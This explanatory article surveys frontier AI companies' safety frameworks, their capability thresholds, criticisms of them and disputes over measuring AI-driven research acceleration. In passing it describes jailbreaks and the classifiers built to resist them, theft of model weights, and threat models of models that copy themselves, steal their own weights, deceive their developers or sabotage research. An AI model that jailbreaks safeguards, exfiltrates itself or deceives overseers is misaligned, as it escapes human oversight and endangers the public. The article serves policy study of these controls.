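# Criticisms of AI companies' safety frameworks: disputed thresholds and the case against the whole approach

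## What the frameworks promise and the two kinds of criticism

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will manage catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

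The frameworks address very large harms, and all three companies handle lesser ones under other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the worst potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

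### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or wait until it does. Biological weapons are a convenient example because all three companies cover them and OpenAI has written out its procedure in some detail.

A company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a disaster. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The causal path to harm must be plausible, the company must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. In biology, the worry is a terrorist group that wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the skill.

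The next part of a framework is the capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its lower biological threshold at a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold is therefore defined by what people could do with the model's help, not by a test score. Nobody can check that directly without helping novices build weapons, so the company has to rely on proxies.

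Those proxies are mostly automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best supporting software they can find, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's leaders, which can order slower studies with outside experts or in a real laboratory. A high score leads the panel to make what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment about whether the model has reached the threshold, but does not determine the outcome.

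If the answer is yes, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring to catch people who get round the refusals, and limits on who may use the model. Security controls protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who steals them can remove the other protections. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards as a whole and recommends release, more testing or stronger measures, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

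The last step is delay, and OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, differ in what has to wait. A High model significantly increases the danger from existing kinds of attack, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. Safeguards must then be in place during development too, whether or not the company plans a release. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not worked out which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level, and until it did so, its instruction was to "halt further development".

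### Three current documents

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same sequence but uses different terms. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. An alert threshold slightly below each level should warn staff before a model reaches that level between two assessments. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

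Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and has changed their meaning twice. In the first policy, the term covered both classes of model and the protections each class needed. From October 2024, it meant only the protections. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security measures. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe protections that already exist. It found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and now describes the kind of argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

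| Company and version | Risk categories | Levels | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | One threshold for each category; ASL-3 names protections now in use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks |
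| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in two categories | An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name |

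The Anthropic and Google texts were recently still in force. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found no newer edition from Google in late September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its text.

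The categories overlap only partly. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and only Google has a threshold for manipulation. But all three companies set an AI research threshold, for models that automate or greatly speed up the development of better AI.

The companies differ more in what they will delay, and when. Google holds back an outside release until its governance function accepts the remaining risk, but it lets development continue as long as it judges the security of the weights adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It now commits to delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make a convincing case that catastrophic risk is contained, while its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both commitments apply only to models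 that cross its AI research threshold, though Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. OpenAI's wording is the firmest of the three, but it also has an exception. The company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

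### How the idea spread

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its framework, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more signed afterwards. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

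METR found measures to limit misuse after release in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. The framework of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, deals more with illegal discrimination and insecure code than with catastrophe. Criticism of the if-then design therefore applies more to the leading developers than to some of the companies that came later.

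Lawmakers have since borrowed from the frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research institute, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that built on them. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies have mostly kept their own frameworks separate from the documents they write for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new legal duties, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and went further than the law in places. Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal obligations and still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

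The companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. Google's went through four in 23 months. Both companies state at the start of their current texts that they expect more changes because the science of measuring these risks is young. That reason is fair, but it also means that anyone who relies on a threshold has to consider how soon it may change.

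### Would a corrected threshold satisfy the critic?

Criticisms of the frameworks fall into two kinds. In a threshold critique, the critic accepts the if-then design but argues that a particular threshold is too high, too vague, badly measured or missing. A company can answer this by editing its document. In a whole-approach critique, the critic would still object if every threshold were well drawn, and usually wants something that editing the thresholds cannot provide, such as an outside body with the power to enforce them.

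OpenAI's treatment of persuasion drew a criticism that is clearly about thresholds. The company's 2023 framework tracked the risk that a model could become extraordinarily good at changing people's minds. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of it needed a response from society at large. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic replied that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that early tracking of risks is "the whole point of a Preparedness Framework". This criticism accepts the framework's purpose, and OpenAI could resolve it by restoring the category with a sensible threshold.

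Google's April 2026 edition drew criticism of the whole approach. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer welcomed the new Tracked Capability Levels and the stricter security standard, but found the governance section thin and objected that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Changing every Critical Capability Level would not fix that problem. The reviewer does not reject the framework and thinks the new edition is better than the old one, so critics of the whole approach do not necessarily want to scrap the documents.

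Redrawn thresholds are harder to assign to one kind of criticism. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing and faster work on stronger safeguards but no longer automatically requires them. Anthropic said the abilities it had first described did not call for ASL-3 protections. That may well have been right, and threshold critics want badly placed thresholds corrected. But Anthropic also revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and Constantin reported the rewrite after a model called Astra had come close to the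 Critical level for cybersecurity.

Even if each revision is an honest correction, the series of revisions can be evidence against the design. If a company can change a threshold whenever a model approaches it, the threshold does not constrain the company, however well it is defined. So a critic may accept a new threshold and still object to how the company changed it. Two relevant questions are which direction the threshold moved and whether the company would have had the same reason to move it if no model had been close to it. The record is mixed. In one case, OpenAI left a threshold in place long enough for a model to cross it. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it described the model's abilities in terms close to the April 2025 wording.

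One person can hold both kinds of objection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, raises concerns about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI's High level specifically requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, so a cyber threshold set too high would delay those safeguards too. The response also objects that OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Moving the cyber threshold would address the concern about cyberattacks but not the one about how sure OpenAI must be.

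The frameworks' critics often fear the same events even when their objections differ. Those who want a lower biological threshold and those who want binding law are mostly worried about engineered pandemics, attacks on vital computer systems, and AI development that escapes human control. The companies share much of this worry, including the critics' concern about competition. Google writes that its recommended security levels will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. Anthropic warns that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It thinks the best way to put its own recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

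## The case for conditional commitments

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea behind these frameworks, warns that voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risks from AI. METR reworded that passage a month after publication because readers worried that the proposal would look like a substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. The paper claims only that the risk of catastrophe would be significantly lower than under business as usual if many companies adopted good policies.

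### Agreement without a shared forecast

In 2023, some people thought AI could soon be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium. Others thought it was too early to worry, and that researchers had to build more advanced systems before they could understand the threats. METR argued that both groups could accept an if-then commitment without changing their forecasts. People who expect danger soon will expect the commitment to take effect soon, while sceptics will expect it to require little more than testing.

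This bargain depends on the accuracy of the tests. METR said its argument held if they were accurate enough, but admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms.

Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, helped METR develop the idea. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, explains it more fully with an example. A would-be attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the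 advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. Someone who doubts that any model will ever be this capable can still agree to the rule, and can argue about the 10 percent without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

Karnofsky argued for deciding in advance because dangerous abilities could appear quickly, while some safeguards take years to build. A company that expects a model with such abilities in three years can work backwards to the staff and research it needs now. It does not have to foresee every threat, because some protections, such as strong security for model weights, help against many of them. He accepted that the method suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that it would not satisfy people who think the risks are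 huge and imminent, since no test can fully rule out a hidden capability.

The defenders expected the early versions to be poor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat risk management as they treat their products, releasing something early and improving it. He worried that a company that had to get its policy right the first time would publish nothing, or something very vague. On this view, revising a threshold is normal maintenance, and a critic has to show that a particular change was bad.

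### A pause with a condition attached

In 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at 10 to 90 percent if developers built transformative AI soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once and enforced the pause through regulation. But few people did, and he was unsure about the partial pauses that campaigners might get instead. A ban in some countries could drive researchers to others, and a temporary ban on large training runs alone could lead to a burst of very fast progress when it ended. He thought many more people would agree that certain conditions would justify a pause, and they could add further conditions later.

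Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, went further that year and argued that such policies were the best way to get a pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause, rather than a permanent stop, must have some idea of when it should end, and he advised writing that condition into the policy. A list of thresholds would also give companies and governments something specific to adopt, which calls for a pause had not done. He further argued that companies would find it easier to commit to giving up profits they might make in future than profits they were already making.

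Hubinger described a plan in which companies would promise to stop at certain capabilities until they met certain safety targets, and governments would then make those promises law for all developers. Before models became capable of seizing power, regulators would require developers to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Developers that couldn't would have to stop scaling up their models and put their resources into interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. People who wanted a complete stop could campaign for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

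One critic replied that a model might pass every test anyone had thought of and still be dangerous in a way nobody had considered. Hubinger agreed, and said this was why the final test had to be a test of understanding. The plan therefore relied on science that researchers had yet to develop and laws that governments had yet to pass. Hubinger acknowledged this and said any of the steps could fail.

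### Three goals, and one that was not a goal

By February 2026, Karnofsky worked for Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy. When the company published version 3.0 that month, he listed three goals he had held in 2023.

The first was a forcing function, meaning a public target that pushes a company to build safeguards faster than it otherwise would. A promise the company can break can still do this, because a company that has called a model unsafe without certain protections will be embarrassed if it lacks them, and will work to avoid that.

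The second was a testbed for regulation. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards were practical, and lawmakers could then require them. Karnofsky hoped voluntary practices would become the minimum if political support for regulation was strong, though they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

Finally, he wanted common knowledge about risk. Companies would tie their test results to specific ways models could cause disaster, so people could agree on whether models were becoming dangerous. Anthropic had similar hopes, and planned to use each threshold to urge other companies and governments to act. It now concedes that this mostly did not happen, because its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them.

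Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said many critics had attacked the policies for failing at something they were never meant to do. The 2023 documents only partly support him. METR included an escape clause for a company whose rivals pressed ahead, but it also listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good policy. It suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause if a model had the potential to cause human extinction. GovAI notes that the text of Anthropic's policy once described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers therefore had good reason to expect a pause, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company has since chosen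 to slow down briefly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks before it trained its next model.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The best evidence that conditional commitments act as a forcing function concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the defences Anthropic introduced in May 2025 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The ASL-3 filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, check the user's messages and the model's answers as they appear. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can generate similar examples and train a better classifier on them. It mainly aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which repeatedly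 extract long chains of useful instructions, and does not try to block every commonly available fact.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like its policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But much of the difficulty was getting people across a large company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live service and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the official in charge of it took part in decisions across the company. Anthropic also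 published a report explaining why it thought the defences were good enough. When someone later proposed weakening them, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

His view of security is mixed. He told 80,000 Hours that after Anthropic adopted its first policy, the security team said it needed more staff to comply, and it got them. Anthropic later combined more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice.

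Karnofsky welcomes the extra staff but is less sure that the weights deserved so much of their attention. In the interview he said that a lone terrorist able to steal a model, retrain it and run it would already need considerable resources, and would probably have an easier route. He also worries that Anthropic neglected duller security work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read it less strictly, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that reading without the new limits on data. Anthropic adopted the less strict reading in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard.

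From these cases Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak target was both, while the security standard was either unambitious or out of reach, depending on how it was read. Much of this difference comes from the problems themselves. Anthropic runs the service that attackers try to jailbreak, so it can watch for attempts and repair a weakness after someone finds it. When a company protects model weights, a single weak point can undo the other protections, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, and the company cannot take back a stolen copy.

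The next levels of Anthropic's old policy were even harder to meet, because staff understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible". The people drafting the early policies had worked out what would make the risk low, and Karnofsky had assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do. He now thinks such targets do harm. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

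Anthropic insiders give different accounts of how the policy created useful pressure. Nick Joseph, who works on training Anthropic's models, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because the company could not earn money from a model until the model was safe to release. Karnofsky thinks most of the effect came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal. If he is right, a company can get much of the benefit without the threat of delay, and the "then" part of an if-then commitment matters less than its defenders first thought.

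Anthropic is now testing that possibility with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run since April. Anthropic had initially been only moderately confident that it would succeed. This supports Karnofsky's view, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

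### How far to trust an insider

Karnofsky is open about his conflicts of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, cofounded Anthropic and is its president, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy. 80,000 Hours is also tied to him, since its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which he used to lead. His account also supports the revision he led, since the success with jailbreaks is a reason to keep public targets and the trouble with security is a reason to drop rigid ones.

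But some of what he reports is awkward for him or his employer. He is unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth the effort, accepts blame for stressing the security of model weights, and describes pressure to play down risks. These admissions make the rest more believable. He also saw decisions that outsiders could not, so his account is good evidence of how staff used the policy.

It is weaker evidence that the defences depended on the policy, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Anthropic says that some other developers now use similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have followed its example, as defenders of such policies had hoped, or fear of a disaster might have led all of these companies, including Anthropic, to build something similar anyway. Anthropic also says it could introduce these protections at reasonable cost, so the case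 does not show what a company would do if the required safeguards were very expensive.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written when Anthropic and OpenAI had only the first versions of their frameworks, called the policies net-positive, though too vague and no replacement for public policy. It treated promises such as Anthropic's commitment to pause as costly signals that the companies were serious. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause, so this argument for its policy is now much weaker.

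Karnofsky's argument can hold without the promise, but he does not expect it to hold for every company. He thinks these policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously, and that a company that made such a commitment just to look good would probably abandon it as soon as it became a real constraint.

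## Disputes over autonomy and AI research thresholds

An AI research threshold concerns a model's effects inside the company that sets it, whereas a biological threshold concerns the help a model could give a stranger. A model that is good at AI research first helps its own developer, which then builds the next model sooner. The danger is that new abilities will arrive faster than staff can test for them and build safeguards. To know whether this is happening, a company has to estimate how fast it would have moved without its own models, and most disputes over these thresholds are about that estimate.

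### From self-copying to research speed

The first thresholds of this kind dealt with autonomy, a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction. OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 grouped several dangers under "model autonomy". A model reached High if it could do open-ended work on a real machine-learning codebase, or gather money and computing power unaided in a controlled experiment. It reached Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely alone. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still High after safeguards, and to stop developing one that was still Critical.

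In 2025, OpenAI divided this category. It kept High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement because it saw a hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities as a distinct and possibly irreversible danger that needed its own tests. It made self-replication and long-range autonomy research categories, which it studies without setting levels, because it thought their threat models were still immature. So if a model can earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself, that ability alone no longer triggers safeguards. OpenAI's listed response is to convert self-replication into a tracked category. A model with long-range autonomy needs a report on safeguards against misalignment if it also reaches High or Critical in any tracked category.

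A model reaches the new High level for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI requires only security controls at this level. Reaching it doesn't by itself require OpenAI to add protections against misuse or misalignment before releasing the model or using it throughout its own research. OpenAI describes the level as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

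A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. The gap between Critical and the level below it is wide, because a model that is not a superhuman researcher could make OpenAI's progress three times as fast as in 2024 and face no requirement beyond security.

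Anthropic's thresholds moved in the same direction in October 2024, when it turned self-copying into a checkpoint and its binding thresholds in this area covered only research. AI R&D-4 covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had addressed the risks of misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 covered a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required at least the next level of security. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also had a level for a model that could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running. Google later dropped that level and kept two for research. One covered AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, with no fixed multiple, and the other covered a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. A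 model that could support itself on rented hardware but did not speed up research would fall below both.

### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold. Anthropic would consider it crossed once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model could now do a junior researcher's whole job without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not double the pace of progress. A separate sabotage threshold covered some of the danger from misaligned models working inside the company, but nothing replaced AI R&D-4 as an early marker of automation.

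Anthropic dropped the dates five weeks later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a set of models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be one that could lead to still greater acceleration if it continued.

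This wording made the threshold easier to meet because Anthropic could act on a forecast, but a company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would no longer meet it. That exclusion makes sense if the worry is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but less sense if the worry is that abilities advance faster than safeguards, since staff have equally little time to respond whatever the cause.

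The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), raised the threshold again. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI, and twice as fast as the fastest period of at least three model generations that it has seen without significant AI help. Further acceleration must now seem likely, where before it only had to be possible. Models could therefore double the pace Anthropic would otherwise have expected and still fall below the threshold, if some earlier period had been unusually fast or if further acceleration was uncertain.

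Using the fastest earlier period as the baseline is reasonable because AI progress is uneven, and a company that compares a good year with an average one may mistake an ordinary burst of progress for the effect of automation. But the change also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic's models were getting close to it.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that two years of progress at the baseline rate happen in one year. Its example uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of that growth in one year would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

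An example with invented numbers, on a simpler scale where gains add up, shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose that an index of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and by 15 points a year in 2024–2025. Assume that AI contributed little to research in either period and that a point means the same thing throughout. In a later year, the index rises by 28.5 points, which is 1.9 times the 2024–2025 rate.

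| Test | Assumed baseline, points a year | Gain needed | Result for a year of 28.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as 2018–2024 | 10 | 20 | Crossed, at 2.85 times the baseline |
| Twice as fast as 2024–2025 | 15 | 30 | Not crossed, at 1.9 times the baseline |

A year of 28.5 points easily passes the first test but narrowly fails the second. A year of 20 points would also pass the first test, though it would be only a third faster than 2024–2025. If the earlier period had instead averaged 20 points a year, the first test would be the harder one, because it would require 40 points, far more than 28.5.

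The July wording requires two more judgements from Anthropic. If AI tools were already helping significantly in 2025, that period cannot serve as a baseline, and on the first set of assumptions the threshold falls. If Anthropic thinks that new data centres alone would have raised the rate to 18 points, the threshold rises to 36. Both judgements concern a world without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. OpenAI avoids some of this by fixing 2024 as its reference year, but its Critical level is a fivefold speed-up. If OpenAI's own 2024 rate was 15 points, reaching that level would take a pace of 75 points a year for several months.

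### When the tests run out

Anthropic could once argue that its models were below the threshold because they failed research tasks that a capable researcher could do, but this argument weakens as the models stop failing. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the user wunan quoted a critic of one of the company's system cards, the documents that report a model's test results. The critic said that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation, meaning that models had nearly reached the top scores. Staff who used the model heavily reported that it had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. The critic suspected that they were exaggerating, but thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Outside evaluators have the same trouble with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues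 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded for METR that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

When tests are inconclusive, companies rely on surveys and judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

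METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, which indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case depended substantially on the survey and on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

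There is good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement, and in February 2026 it thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it called the new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

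Another system card reported a much larger productivity gain from Mythos, a later Anthropic model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asks what question the staff answered in the survey and how long they spent on it. It recommends that Anthropic publish its leaders' considered view, using a precise definition, and say so if it doesn't take the survey seriously. The post's title ends by saying that a real fourfold gain would "radically shorten my timelines", meaning the author's forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive.

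Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code produced at Anthropic, rather than surveys, to estimate how much AI had increased researchers' output. The company had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) accepted that this did not mean eight times as much research, but calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with it. Even if Kwa is right, his figure measures the work that goes into research, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how much the models improve, which is much harder to double.

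### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best public evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

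METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

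When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier research may have sped up less.

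AP (2026) reported the finding as a comparison with Anthropic's pace a year earlier, but METR's baseline was a period of about nineteen months. That period may not match the baseline in Anthropic's policy, which is the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. A threshold of exactly two also lies well inside METR's confidence interval, so the index alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

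Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it reported its main conclusions freely. The redacted evidence might have settled more, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

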